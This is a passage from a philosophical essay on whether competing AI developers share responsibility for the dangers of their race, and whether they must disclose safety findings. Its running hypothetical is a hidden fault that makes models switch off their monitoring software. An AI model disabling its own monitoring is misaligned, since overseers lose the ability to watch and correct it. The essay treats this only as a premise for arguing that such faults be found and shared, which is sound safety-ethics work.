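Some developers say they deplore the race but have joined it to make it safer. Anthropic's defence of its strategy is the best-known example. On Kutz's view, disapproval alone would not clear such a company of complicity. Some of the airmen thought the bombing was a necessary evil and others regretted it, but they all took part. Regret may still affect how others should respond to a participant.

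A developer of this kind may even come closer than its competitors to intending to act jointly with them. It hopes to set an example and needs others to follow it, so its plan includes what they will do, whereas a company that only wants to sell the best models would be happy to have the market to itself. If the developer's competitors adopt its precautions as part of a common effort, they will all share a goal, and each company will have a participatory intention.

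But their shared goal would then be better safety, which is nothing to be ashamed of. The extra speed is a separate effect of Anthropic's decision to build frontier models. Amodei has conceded that being ahead accelerates the field, so the company can foresee this effect. It resembles the wasp that came in when Kutz let out the cat, except that Kutz did not know about the wasp. A developer that knows its presence at the frontier speeds up its competitors has to justify being there.

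The company might say that its competitors have left it with no innocent choice. Williams (2018), *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms*, contains a Kantian argument that can help such a company up to a point. It starts from Kant's claim that one must tell the truth even to a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his victim is. Tamar Schapiro, whose work Williams discusses, thinks the murderer has made honesty pointless, and that one should look for a substitute that honours the same ideal of decent dealings between people. A lie may be the best substitute available, but it is still a lesser evil, and one can reasonably regret having had to tell it.

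Williams extends this to large-scale harms. He thinks people in rich countries lend moral support to a destructive economy just by taking part in it, even if they oppose it and cannot avoid taking part while they remain active members of society. He is therefore not quite calling them guilty. He sees admitting complicity as a small step towards withdrawing that support, but as mere hand-wringing without a real willingness to change things.

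A developer has more choice than Williams's citizens. Nobody has to train frontier models to live in a modern society, and the university laboratory works on safety without doing so. The company may have a good reason for joining the race, for instance if it can make its competitors more careful. Joining might then be a lesser evil, like the lie to the murderer, but the justification would hold only as long as the company was really making the race safer.

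Suppose a company that joined the race for this reason finds the hidden fault but keeps the test and the repair secret to protect its lead. It still adds to the pressure on its competitors, but withholds one of the main benefits that were supposed to justify that pressure. It cannot defend the secrecy just by saying that it needs the lead to stay influential, because that influence was meant to make other companies' models safer. It would have to show that sharing the finding would take away its power to prevent something worse. A company that never claimed to be racing for everyone's sake does not face this objection, although it may face others.

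### Whether an accomplice must make a difference

John Gardner rejects the idea that people can be complicit in a wrong without affecting it. Gardner (2007), *Complicity and Causality*, distinguishes wrongdoers from accomplices by the kind of causal contribution they make. For example, a hired killer causes the death himself, while the person who hires him makes a difference through what the killer does. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin also require an accomplice to make a causal contribution.

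*Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* (2013) makes a related case against Kutz. It holds that someone can be accountable for an event only if her actions and intentions help to explain why it happened. Without that condition, it is hard to see what important purpose assigning responsibility would serve.

Kutz's defenders can point to a lookout who stands guard outside a shop during a burglary. No police come, so he never has to give a warning, and the burglars would have succeeded without him. Most people would still call him an accomplice. Gardner could reply that a burglary with a lookout is a different event from one without. But this seems too broad, because by the same reasoning a passer-by who wished the burglars good morning would also have changed the event. A better reply for Gardner's side is that the lookout made success more likely when he took up his post, even though his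 help turned out not to be needed. We may object to his presence because it increased the risk, in which case his intention alone would not be what makes him complicit.

The leading developers meet the causal condition, because they affect the danger both through their own models and through the pressure they put on one another. The dispute therefore matters little for them, but it matters more for a company that is years behind. Such a company might announce that it has joined the race, yet never come near the frontier or change what any competitor does. On Gardner's view, it would not be complicit in the danger the others create. Kutz's Complicity Principle would not implicate it either, because there is no joint project. The quasi-participatory basis might implicate it if it shares the leaders' practices and attitudes, but it would be strange to expect much from a company whose racing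 has no effect.

Gardner is in one way stricter than Kutz. He thinks avoiding wrongdoing is everyone's concern, whoever would commit it, so someone who fails to prevent another person's wrong can sometimes be an accomplice. In practice he expects people to attend mostly to their own wrongs, because they are usually best placed to prevent those. If one of the competing developers were about to commit a wrong by releasing a model with the hidden fault, the university laboratory might become complicit by staying silent, although it never raced. Gardner's theory therefore explains how each developer can be implicated in what its competitors do, but it also makes developers less different from bystanders, and the argument for a special obligation depends on that difference.

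### Widening the principle

Other critics object that the Complicity Principle covers too little. They argue that motorists and others cause climate change together, and that it should not matter whether the motorists think of themselves as having a common goal. They propose replacing intentional participation with knowing contribution, so that I would be accountable for what others do whenever I knowingly contribute to a harm that our combined behaviour causes.

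This version plainly applies to AI developers whose leaders have warned about the race, but it also applies to many others. Chip suppliers contribute knowingly to the danger, and investors and some customers may too. So would a university laboratory that published a training method knowing that developers would use it to go faster. Some of these parties may well be accountable, but the amended principle needs a way to distinguish their positions from that of the developers. Kutz's distinction between the vice president and the shipping clerk will not help much, because it depends on how closely each is committed to the company's goal, and nobody has the goal of making competitors faster.

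Brölde, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Fault Is It?*, keep a causal condition but broaden it, for harms that nobody coordinated, to include causation as production. Roughly, this means that a cause helps to bring about an effect through a process that connects them, even if the effect would have happened anyway. If I empty a bucket into a cellar that is already flooded, my water is part of the flood although the cellar would have flooded without it. This account suits pollution, since a driver's exhaust is part of what heats the atmosphere, but it suits the race less well. When one developer's model causes a disaster, a competitor may have contributed only by making that developer hurry, which is easier to describe as making a difference to a decision than as helping to produce the damage.

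Brölde and colleagues also draw on the idea of moral taint, that a person can be stained by association with a wrong. They reconsider how voluntary a contribution must be and how foreseeable the harm must be to the contributor. These two conditions are easier to apply to developers than to drivers. A commuter may have no other way to get to work and little idea of what her exhaust will do, whereas the leading developers chose to build frontier models, and several of their leaders have described the danger themselves.

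## Whether joint contribution creates a duty stronger than beneficence

A developer can accept responsibility for its part in the danger and still dispute how much it must give up to reduce it. The second premise of the argument for sharing is that those who jointly create a hazard owe more towards reducing it than bystanders do. The university laboratory has served as the bystander, but it also knows less about frontier models than the company does and would usually lose less by speaking. Testing the premise requires a bystander that matches the company in both respects.

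### The same finding in two places

Suppose the company and the laboratory have both discovered why models switch off their monitoring software, and both have the test and the repair. Whichever publishes will lose a contract and have to dismiss forty researchers. Other developers would take the warning equally seriously from either. The company has already repaired its own model, so the remaining danger comes from its competitors' models. The only difference left is that the company has been racing.

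If the fault could lead to a catastrophe, both laboratories should publish, because preventing many deaths matters far more than saving forty jobs. This is a problem for the second premise, because the worse the danger is, the more beneficence already requires, and the less a special obligation can add.

The laboratory's and the company's duties begin to differ when the sacrifices are repeated. If a new fault is found every few months and each disclosure eliminates another forty jobs, the laboratory could reasonably say after the third disclosure that it has done its share. The company can't say this so easily while it keeps racing, since it is still adding to the danger. Their duties differ in a similar way when the benefit of disclosure is uncertain, for instance because competitors might find the fault themselves within weeks.

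Contributing to a danger seems to increase how much a person must sacrifice to help, though someone might reply that it decides only who should help first. Suppose a man has pushed a stranger into a cold river. A passer-by may refuse to go in if she would probably break a leg, but most people would not let the man refuse for that reason, even if he were the only person there. He acted alone, however, and the doubt about the second premise is whether each of several contributors also has this stronger duty.

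The company also differs from the laboratory in having to look for hazards, since otherwise it would not know what it was exposing people to. Beneficence leaves the laboratory much choice about whom to help and how, so it could give up AI and study batteries instead. If the company's speed leads competitors to test less, it also has reason to look for faults they are likely to miss, such as those in a training method they all use. A duty to inspect every competitor's model would go too far, partly because the competitors would refuse.

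If the laboratory stays silent and people die, their families can call the laboratory callous. If the company stays silent, the families can also say that it helped put the victims in danger and then withheld something that would have protected them. Because competitors were racing too, they have less to complain about than their customers and the public, who were not.

If both publish and a catastrophe happens anyway, any help the laboratory gives the survivors is the kind that anyone might give. The company, however, still owes the survivors an explanation of how its racing affected the other developers, and perhaps a share of the cost of recovery. Its disclosure would count in its favour but would not undo the pressure it had put on everyone else.

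These judgements draw on what people owe one another, whereas the company and the laboratory are organisations. However, Collins and Lawford-Smith (2016) argue in *Collectives' and individuals' obligations* that groups can have the same kinds of obligation as individuals, including obligations not to cause harm and to help the needy. They also argue that these obligations count as heavily in deciding what a group should do overall as they do for individuals.

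In *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?*, Collins takes the more radical view that the obligations of states, businesses and non-profits are never overdemanding. She denies that an obligation is too demanding for a group just because fulfilling it would be too demanding for the members, or because it would frustrate deep preferences that the group is permitted to have.

If she is right, the company cannot justify keeping its finding secret by arguing that giving up half its lead is too much to ask. But a university is also a collective agent, so it could not object to too great a sacrifice either, and one of the main differences between the two would disappear. People who want the companies to disclose might welcome this result, but it would make the second premise less important, because beneficence could require the same sacrifice without it.

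### A duty on anyone able to help

Unlike a single disclosure, a lasting exchange of findings requires a body that does not yet exist. Collins discusses problems of this kind in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013). She starts from a puzzle:

1. Only moral agents can have duties to act, and a group without enough structure is not a moral agent.
2. An agent can have a duty to do only what it is able to do.
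3. Some valuable actions require a structured group, and sometimes no such group exists.
4. In those cases, apparently, neither a group nor any individual has a duty to perform the action.

Collins's solution is a duty to collectivise, which requires each party to take steps towards forming a group able to act. A company has to propose an exchange, see how the others respond, and adjust its next step to bring them closer to agreement, but it does not have to produce the exchange by itself. *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (Kahn 2023) explains that Collins assigns this duty to those who could solve a morally pressing problem together, provided that no existing agent or other possible group is better placed.

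These conditions do not depend on who caused the problem. If the laboratory could bring the companies to a meeting or run a secure database for their reports, it has a duty to do so. Collins's argument, like those of Held and Isaacs, therefore gives the developers a good reason to organise but gives no reason to think that their racing increases what they owe.

Basing the duty on ability alone also has an uncomfortable result. A developer that dismissed its safety team would have fewer findings to contribute and be less able to assess anyone else's, so it would seem to owe less, even if it raced as hard as before. Persson and Hedlund (2021), in *The future of AI in our hands?*, suggest a way to avoid this. They point out that ability is not fixed, so if another principle, such as desert, requires a party to take on more responsibility, it may also require that party to become more able. A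 developer would then have to rebuild its safety team because of its part in the race, a reason that ability alone does not provide.

### A duty on those who add to the harm

Elizabeth Kahn's argument concerns harms that result from many uncoordinated acts and are worse than the sum of the wrongs in the individual acts. In one of her cases, twenty people release chemical A into a lake, thirty release chemical B and forty release chemical C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but together they produce a gas that kills six people.

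Kahn looks for rules that nobody could reasonably reject, meaning that no alternative is better overall. She assumes that most people will follow the rules but some will not. Her argument proceeds roughly as follows:

1. A morality is deficient if it leaves people exposed to serious harm that others can foresee and avoid.
2. A ban on every kind of act that sometimes adds to such harm would take away too much freedom.
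3. A rule that restrained only the smallest group able to prevent the harm would cost less, but it would fail as soon as one member disobeyed, and it would burden that group unfairly.
4. A rule that restrained everyone whose acts might help to cause the harm would be fairer and more reliable, but people would make sacrifices without knowing whether enough others would do the same.
5. An institution that could coordinate everyone would usually prevent the harm at lower cost, and people are able to create one.
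6. So people have a duty to take steps towards such an institution, and to restrain themselves in the meantime if serious harm is close.

The rule in step 3 comes from Derek Parfit. In the lake case, it would require only the twenty people with chemical A to stop. Similarly, if the two leading developers could together end the race by slowing down, only those two would have to do so, and either could prevent this by refusing. The rule in step 4 comes from Julia Nefsky. It applies while the outcome is still "up in the air" and stops applying once restraint can no longer help.

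Kahn is writing about problems with an enormous number of contributors, such as climate change and gentrification. She grants that informal coordination may be enough when there is an obvious and fair solution and enough willingness to adopt it. These conditions are easier to meet among five companies.

In a note on how she differs from Collins, Kahn writes that her account requires contributors to organise against the problems they "will otherwise continue to help create". This requirement would distinguish the racing company from the laboratory, but it does not follow from the six steps, which concern protecting the people at risk and sharing the burden fairly. Later in the article, Kahn leaves open whether the duty falls on contributors, on everyone able to coordinate, on those who benefit, or on everybody.

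Placing the duty on contributors rather than on everyone needs a further argument. Robert Jubb prefers to give everyone an equal duty, because contributors often have little control over their contribution. That is a good point about commuters, but not about developers, which chose to build frontier models. A developer can also lighten its burden by leaving the race, whereas the laboratory, which contributes nothing now, could not avoid an equal share by contributing less. It seems fairer to place a burden on those who could have avoided it.

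Kahn's words "continue to help create" also limit the duty. A developer that closed its frontier programme would no longer be adding to the danger, so on this account it would seem to have no further duty to organise. Yet it might still know about the hidden fault, and its competitors might still be using methods they adopted in a hurry to keep up with it. Someone who digs a hole in a footpath still has a duty to fence it after they stop digging. The second premise covers a developer's past contributions as well as its continuing ones, so Kahn's duty supports only part of it.

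### Responsibility through connection

Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006) offers another way to connect a party's conduct with what it should do next. The anti-sweatshop movement inspired her theory, according to *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016). Consumers in that movement felt responsible for distant garment workers' working conditions, although they had done nothing wrong by buying clothes.

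Young argues that obligations of justice arise from social structures and do not depend on people living under the same government. Those who take part in a structure help produce its results, even when they follow the accepted rules. If the results are unjust, the participants share responsibility for changing them. Since none of them controls the structure, they can meet this responsibility only by acting together.

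Young contrasts her social connection model with a liability model, which assigns responsibility to particular wrongdoers for what they have done. Her model does not isolate perpetrators and is mostly forward-looking. It also brings into question background conditions that the liability model takes for granted. In the AI industry, one such condition might be the expectation that a serious company releases a better model every few months. No single company created that expectation, but each release reinforces it.

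Participants in an unjust structure can work out what they should do about it by considering their power over it, the privilege they get from it, their interest in changing it, and their collective ability, meaning how easily they can act through existing organisations. A leading developer has great power over the pace of the race, earns money from the race, and has employees and industry contacts who could start negotiations within a week. The people most at risk have the strongest interest in change, so they share the responsibility, though they have much less power.

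The laboratory may also be connected to the race, since it trains researchers whom the companies hire and may depend on the companies' models for its own work. So Young's theory, unlike the second premise, probably puts the laboratory and the developer in the same category. It gives the developer more responsibility because the developer has more power and gains more.

That may be enough for many purposes, but the theory does not determine how much either party must sacrifice. The 2016 article also describes the responsibility as political rather than moral or legal. If so, it is hard to argue from it that the developer wrongs anyone in particular by keeping its finding secret.

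Kahn worries that if people share responsibility for an outcome, we may judge each of them by whether the outcome happens, although it depends on what the others do. A developer that offered its findings to everyone could then appear to have failed because its competitors refused. Kahn's duty to take steps avoids this, because a developer can fulfill it by taking every reasonable step, even if no agreement results.

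Explaining the danger by social structures may also let the companies off too lightly. A theory that identifies no perpetrators fits them less well than it fits shoppers, because the companies are few and each has a large effect. A developer that cut a particular test short may deserve blame for doing so, as well as a share of the forward-looking responsibility.

### From blame to duty

The arguments of Collins, Kahn and Young don't depend on blaming anyone for the harm. This may seem needlessly indirect, because if the developers are jointly to blame for a danger, it seems obvious that they have a joint duty to remove it.

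Even in simple cases, people who are jointly to blame for a harm may have no joint duty to repair it. Two neighbours pour used oil into a stream for years, each knowing that the other does the same, and the fish die. Both are to blame. By the time anyone finds out, one has moved abroad and the other is seriously ill. They cannot clean the stream together, so it makes little sense to say that they now have a joint duty to do so. Each may still have an individual duty to pay towards the cleaning, and each might have an individual duty to discuss it if they could reach each other by telephone.

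The neighbours' blame depends on what they knew and could do when they poured the oil, while their duties depend on what they can do now. Similarly, companies can be to blame for racing even if they never had a way to act as one, but they can have a joint duty to run an exchange only if they are at least able to set one up. Blame for the race might therefore give each developer separate duties, such as making amends or approaching its competitors, without giving the developers a duty as a group.

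The remedy need not resemble the offence either. Developers who are to blame for racing too fast might make amends by slowing down or paying for outside inspectors, so their blame alone does not show that they must share their findings.

Blame can also depend on duty. In another note, Kahn credits Collins with the point that we could hold people responsible for a harm because they neglected duties that, if fulfilled, would have prevented it. The developers might then be jointly to blame for a catastrophe partly because each had ignored its duty to help organise. But that duty has to exist before anyone can neglect it, so it must rest on something other than this blame.

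### Exposing people to a risk

Exposing people to danger is a more plausible basis for a duty stronger than beneficence, because it does not require a catastrophe to have happened. Suppose two quarry operators on opposite sides of a mountain road are both licensed to blast rock. Each blast is safe by itself, but two at the same moment could bring the slope down on the road. Nobody has been hurt and neither operator has done anything wrong. Even so, each has to tell the other when it plans to blast, and losing a morning's work to a schedule change would not be an excuse.

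A walker who notices a crack in the slope should also report it, but she doesn't have to survey the slope every week, whereas the quarries do. If a survey reveals a weakness that runs under both sites, the quarry that paid for it cannot keep the result secret just because the other would save money, though it might fairly ask for half the cost. This case has most of the features that the second premise requires, including several contributors who never agreed on anything and a danger that exists only because of what they do together. It suggests that joint contribution can strengthen a duty to share information even before any harm occurs.

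Exposing people to some risk cannot always be enough to create a duty stronger than beneficence. Every driver puts others at risk, and it would be absurd to require each of them to give up half her income for safer roads. The size of the risk also matters, as do whether the people exposed to it benefit or have agreed to it, and how easily the party creating it could act differently. If the developers' leaders are right about the danger, it is far greater than the danger from an ordinary driver, and most of the people exposed were never asked. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is almost impossible will judge the developers as they judge drivers.

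A company could object that the hidden fault comes from a training method, not from the race. It might admit that it should compensate for the haste it causes, but deny any special responsibility for a technical fault in somebody else's model. But if its competitors would have found the fault with two more months of testing, and cut those months to keep up, the race is part of the reason the faulty models are in use. If nobody would have found the fault even without the race, the company is much closer to the laboratory's position on this fault.

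Even if racing is permissible, perhaps because a less careful developer would otherwise take the lead, the duty remains. The quarries may blast, but only if they take precautions. Kahn's theory also covers permissible acts. A well-paid tenant does nothing wrong by moving to a cheaper district, yet she may still have to support a policy that protects people who would be driven out by rising rents. Kahn treats acts that are already wrong differently. People who hunt a species to extinction for pleasure should simply stop, and they do not need a new institution to tell them what to do.

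So if racing is wrong, the developers should stop, and should share what they know at least until the danger has passed. If it is permissible, they may continue as long as they take the precautions compatible with their reason for racing. That reason can also affect who should pay for the precautions. An ambulance driver who speeds to hospital has to use the siren, but she isn't expected to buy it herself. Likewise, a developer that raced purely to benefit the people it endangered could ask the public to share the cost of disclosure. Companies that sell their models and expect a profit have a weaker claim to such help.

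This bears on whether a company has to give up half its lead. A bystander's sacrifice is usually unrelated to the danger. A developer's lead comes partly from the racing that adds to the danger, so losing some of it may leave the company no worse off than if it had raced less hard. To that extent, it is fair to demand more of the company than of the laboratory.

The argument is weaker when a company leads because its research is better, since it did not gain its lead by exposing anyone to a risk. It is also weaker if disclosure threatens the company's survival and not just its lead. The second premise is therefore plausible for ordinary precautions, including searching for faults and warning others about them. Whether it can require a company to give up half its lead depends on how the company got that lead and how much danger the disclosure would remove.

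### Who has the duty

The boundary of the responsible group depends on the ground of the duty. Applied to the main parties in the AI industry, the tests of Collins, Kahn and Young give roughly these results:

| Party | Able to help the developers organise (Collins) | Adds to the danger and will go on doing so (Kahn) | Connected to the race (Young) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Yes | Yes, through their models and their speed | Closely, with great power |
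| Developers far behind | To some extent | Only if the leaders react to them, or their own models are dangerous | Yes, with less power |
| Chip makers | Yes, through terms of sale | Yes, by supplying the race | Closely, and they profit |
| Investors | Yes, through votes and conditions on funding | Yes, if they reward haste | Closely, and they profit |
| Governments | Yes, through law | Only if they fund the race or urge it on | Yes, with great power |
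| University laboratory | Yes | Only if its research speeds up the race | Loosely |

A developer that is two years behind might owe very little under Kahn's test. That would change if the leaders began to hurry because of it, or if it copied a leading model without the precautions. Either could happen within a few months, so the developer should keep checking whether it has started contributing to the danger.

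Chip makers and investors contribute to the danger through other companies' decisions. *Young's Social Connection Model and Corporate Responsibility* describes a similar difficulty with outsourcing, subcontracting and mobile apps, where companies deal with each other at not quite arm's length. Responsibility in these relationships is hard to assign by looking only for past acts by blameworthy parties, and Young's model is in many ways better suited to them. A chip maker has few findings about model failures to share, but it could make joining an exchange of such findings a condition of large orders. An investor could promise not to punish a company for losing part of its lead through disclosure. These steps differ from what a developer has to do, but they respond to the same danger.

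Governments could make the whole problem easier, and Kahn gives three reasons to prefer their involvement. They can divide a complicated task efficiently and share its burdens fairly. More people obey a law than an informal rule, partly because they expect others to obey it. And where several rules would work equally well, a government can settle which one everyone follows. But Kahn observes that governments often fail to act, especially on problems that cross borders, and that they depend on people to create and reform them.

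Persson and Hedlund consider how to divide responsibility for AI using five principles from the climate change debate: effectiveness, equality, desert, need and ability. Effectiveness and ability suggest that big companies and the governments of rich and powerful countries should do more than most individuals. Persson and Hedlund add that anyone given responsibility for something must also be given corresponding influence over it. It would be unreasonable to tell the public that it shares responsibility for the race and then give it no say in how the companies behave.

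### A survey of experts

Many people who study AI risk would put the developers near the top of any such list. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, read one another's answers, and can then change their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

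Each expert rated only the risks he or she knew about, out of a list of 24, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. They rated how responsible seven kinds of party were for addressing each risk, on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, which formed a single category, received a 4 or 5 for most. Members of the public affected by AI received 2 or 3 for most risks, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues describe companies that provide computing power, cloud services or data as having comparatively low responsibility, but elsewhere include them among the parties with moderate to high responsibility for many risks. Investors were not among the seven categories.

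One of the 24 risks was competitive dynamics, a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to gain an advantage. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continued, and about 7% if organisations and governments took pragmatic precautions. Their definition of a catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion, so these are not estimates of the chance of mass death. They still suggest that many specialists consider the race a serious danger and think ordinary measures could reduce it.

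The ratings are good evidence of what informed people expect of developers, so a company could hardly claim to be surprised that others look to it first. The ratings are much weaker evidence for the second premise, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of an obligation to lead efforts against the risk, the capability to address it, and causal influence on the harm. A developer could receive a 5 mainly because it has the best engineers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask about these elements separately.

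The experts gave different reasons in their comments. One held developers primarily responsible because they decide how a model is designed, which is close to an argument from contribution. Another compared them with social media platforms, which share the blame for misinformation with their users but are "the best point of intervention". That is an argument from effectiveness, and it would apply equally to a bystander who was equally able to intervene. A third thought users should bear more responsibility than developers for discrimination by AI systems, just as we blame people who commit crimes with knives more than we blame the knives' manufacturers.

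Only nine of the panel's members said they worked for a frontier AI company, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The experts also read one another's answers between rounds, so their 272 opinions were not independent. More importantly, people who know how AI systems fail are not necessarily authorities on what one party owes another.

A survey could test the premise by describing two parties, only one of which had been racing, with the same finding and the same ability to warn others. Respondents would say how much each party should give up to share the finding, and why.

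## The view that each firm answers only for its own models

Defenders of the separate-responsibility view can accept much of what a developer's critics say about safety. They agree that a company whose model does serious damage cannot excuse itself by saying that its competitors were rushing too. They deny only that a company must also answer for what its competitors build.

The view sets a strict standard. Every catastrophe in the three-firm example comes from some firm's model. If each firm resisted the pressure to shorten its tests and kept its own risk at 2%, the total risk would fall from 11.5% to 5.9%, and the race would add nothing. A defender can therefore argue that the added risk comes from firms neglecting their own models, not from firms failing to look after each other's. The disagreement is about cases where some firms do neglect their models and others have given them a reason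 to.

### Many crimes rather than one

The view's philosophical basis comes from critics of collective responsibility. In *Collective Responsibility* (1948), H. D. Lewis says he is especially certain that nobody can be responsible, in the ethical sense, for another person's conduct. He argues that if guilt were literally shared, a person could become morally worse because of someone else's choice.

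Lewis imagines a burglary by a habitual criminal and a reluctant novice. An acquaintance with a grudge against the victim tempted them and supplied information, someone else covered their escape, and a dealer disposed of the goods. Lewis thinks there were several crimes, not one, and that each person's guilt is proportionate to his own part, though we may say that all five share responsibility. The acquaintance may be the worst of them despite staying away from the robbery.

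Lewis treats social wrongs in the same way. Another philosopher, Gomperz, holds that when a poor woman steals a loaf for her starving children, society is as responsible as she is. Lewis replies that "society" is an abstraction and cannot be guilty of anything. In his view, if anyone is to blame for the theft, she is. Other people are to blame for leaving her in need, each in proportion to what they could have done to help. By the same reasoning, "the AI industry" cannot be guilty of racing, although each company may be guilty of something.

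Jan Narveson (2002), in an article also called *Collective Responsibility*, argues that only individuals can bear full responsibility, because nothing else exists to bear it, and that each person's share should depend on his or her contribution. But Narveson thinks an act can still be an individual's even if it would be impossible without other people. This matters here because no company can race by itself.

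Peter French might see that as evidence for a group. In a passage that Smiley discusses in *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, French points out that some descriptions, such as "disbanded" or "lost the football game", can be true only of a collective. "Raced each other" may look like another, but companies can race without forming a group that does the racing, just as two people can quarrel without forming a group.

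Lewis and Narveson would also deny that a company can be guilty. Lewis allows the law to proceed against a corporation as if it were a person, but only as a practical device. A defender of the separate-responsibility view can treat a company's responsibility as shorthand for that of its directors and executives. Alternatively, the defender can count companies as agents and keep the principle that no agent answers for another's conduct. The defender must then explain why OpenAI is an agent and "the developers" as a group are not, but can do so easily, since only OpenAI has a way of making decisions.

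Smiley thinks critics like Lewis require too much of groups before holding them responsible. She agrees that groups cannot act and intend in the critics' sense, but argues that only one notion of responsibility, a broadly Kantian one, requires them to. She would instead ask whether a group can produce bad things and be blamed for them. Since she has corporations, clubs and nations in mind, her proposal does not obviously extend to rivals with no common organisation. She also warns that people who think they are blaming a group may really be blaming its members. Public anger at "the AI companies" is therefore weak evidence that the companies form a group that could deserve it.

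Lewis's principle is also too narrow to support the separate-responsibility view. It concerns guilt for what others do, and Lewis says that we have extensive duties towards other people. The company that found the hidden fault could accept his whole argument and still owe its competitors' customers a warning.

### Control, knowledge and promises

Defenders can add that a company controls only its own models. Google cannot order Anthropic to test for another month, so it seems unfair to make Google answer for Anthropic's tests. Lewis similarly warns against judging individuals by the state of their society, because they can usually change it only by acting together, which takes leadership and wide agreement.

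But control comes in degrees, even over a company's own products. A developer cannot fully control what customers do with a model after its release, yet people still expect it to answer for misuse that it could have foreseen and made less likely. A developer can also foresee that an early release will hurry its competitors, and it controls its release date. The argument from control shows that a competitor's decision remains the competitor's own, but it leaves open whether a company must answer for making a bad decision more likely.

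Developers also know little about one another's systems, and this ignorance can excuse them. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) distinguishes what would be right if we knew all the relevant facts from what is right given what we have reason to believe, and he thinks blame should depend on the second. Hitler's parents could not have known what would follow from having a child, so nobody should blame them for it. Similarly, nobody should blame a company for a fault in a competitor's model if the company had no reason to suspect it.

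However, people can sometimes act sensibly despite uncertainty. In one of Parfit's examples, rising water has trapped some miners in one of two shafts, and the rescuers have no idea which. Closing the first of three floodgates would save ten lives if the men are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing the second would do the reverse, and closing the third would save nine wherever the men are. The rescuers should close the third, although they know that one of the others would save an extra life. Similarly, a developer that does not know whether its competitors' models share the hidden fault can send them the test to run on their own models.

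Another argument is that competitors have made no promises to one another and may legally compete. Lewis would not be persuaded by the appeal to law, since he insists that a person can be legally innocent and morally guilty. The licensed quarry operators in the earlier example had no agreement either, but they still had to warn each other about their blasting.

Fairness can also create duties where no promise was made. Developers read one another's publications, and a company that used its competitors' safety findings without contributing any would seem to be taking advantage of them. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover discusses David Lyons's example of eight men who offer to push a car uphill when six would be enough. Glover accepts that a man who stands aside may be treating the others unfairly, because they have to push harder. But he sees nothing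 unfair in not voting when one's party is certain to win, since this makes voting no harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on Glover, objects that people who care about fairness may think it wrong not to do one's part even when this burdens nobody.

When a developer keeps a safety finding to itself, its competitors have to repeat the work. The developer therefore has a reason to share the finding even if it never promised to. This reason is limited, though, because it concerns what developers owe one another and not what they owe the people in danger.

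### Diluted responsibility and the role of governments

Some people fear that if all the developers are responsible for the race, none will feel responsible. Lewis thought that gloomy talk of universal guilt encouraged despair and irresponsibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of group punishment that seems to support him. The US Navy sometimes cancels shore leave for all the enlisted sailors on a ship because several have misbehaved. According to the encyclopedia, this damages morale and usually fails.

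However, one company is no less responsible because others are responsible too. According to the encyclopedia, the size of a group matters only if it changes how much each member contributes. The Navy's practice also punishes sailors who did nothing wrong, whereas each developer would have to share its findings because of its own part in the race. People may still feel less responsible in a large group, but a handful of companies can prevent this by agreeing on who does what. The separate-responsibility view has a similar problem, since each company can look after its own models while nobody deals with the dangers of the race.

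The argument that governments should set common rules has more force. Nobody elected the developers, and if a few companies decided how fast AI should advance, they would be deciding for everyone. That is a good reason to let public authorities set the pace, but not to withhold a warning, since a warning does not impose a rule on anyone. Officials cannot write a rule about a fault they have never heard of, so a company that wants to leave the matter to them should at least tell them what it has found.

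### If we stop, someone worse will take our place

A company may also defend racing by arguing that if it stopped, a less careful developer would take its place and the danger would be as great or greater. Tan observed that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all reason roughly this way.

The replacement argument is hard to reconcile with the view that each firm answers only for its own models. On that view, a company has no special reason to worry about the models someone else would build in its place. If it races to protect the public from those models, it is acting on the general duty to prevent harm, and that duty is also a reason to share safety findings with its competitors.

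Glover discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist wishes his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that if he refuses the job somebody else will take it. A hired killer could often say the same, and few people would take the excuse seriously from him. Yet Glover, who judges acts by their consequences, thinks the excuse is hard to rebut for anyone who judges them that way.

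He mainly replies that the scientist has overlooked some consequences. Taking the job may make this kind of work more respectable among the scientist's colleagues. If the scientist refuses on principle, he may slightly improve the moral climate of science, and he can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. He is also free to do something useful instead. If he takes the job intending to work as slowly as he can without being dismissed, the constant pretence may spread to other parts of his life.

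Some of these side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls them spirals. For example, when fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, and then even fewer people buy it. Haste among AI developers can grow in the same way, and perhaps caution can too, as when Altman promised to match Anthropic on independent evaluators. But Glover warns that we often cannot tell where a spiral will begin or how quickly it will grow, so a company that pauses cannot count on starting one.

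Side effects do not always defeat the excuse either. Glover allows that taking the job may be justified if the scientist is obscure, has a large family to support and can find no other work. A refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have had a great effect. A frontier developer is more like Russell than the obscure scientist, since all its competitors would notice if it withdrew.

A developer might say instead that its effect on the race is real but too small to matter. Glover answers this kind of claim with a story about a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The following week, feeling guilty, each bandit takes only one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No bandit does any villager noticeable harm, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction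 of it, however small. On this view, if twenty early releases together lead a competitor to cut thirty days of testing, the developer behind each release is responsible for a day and a half of that cut.

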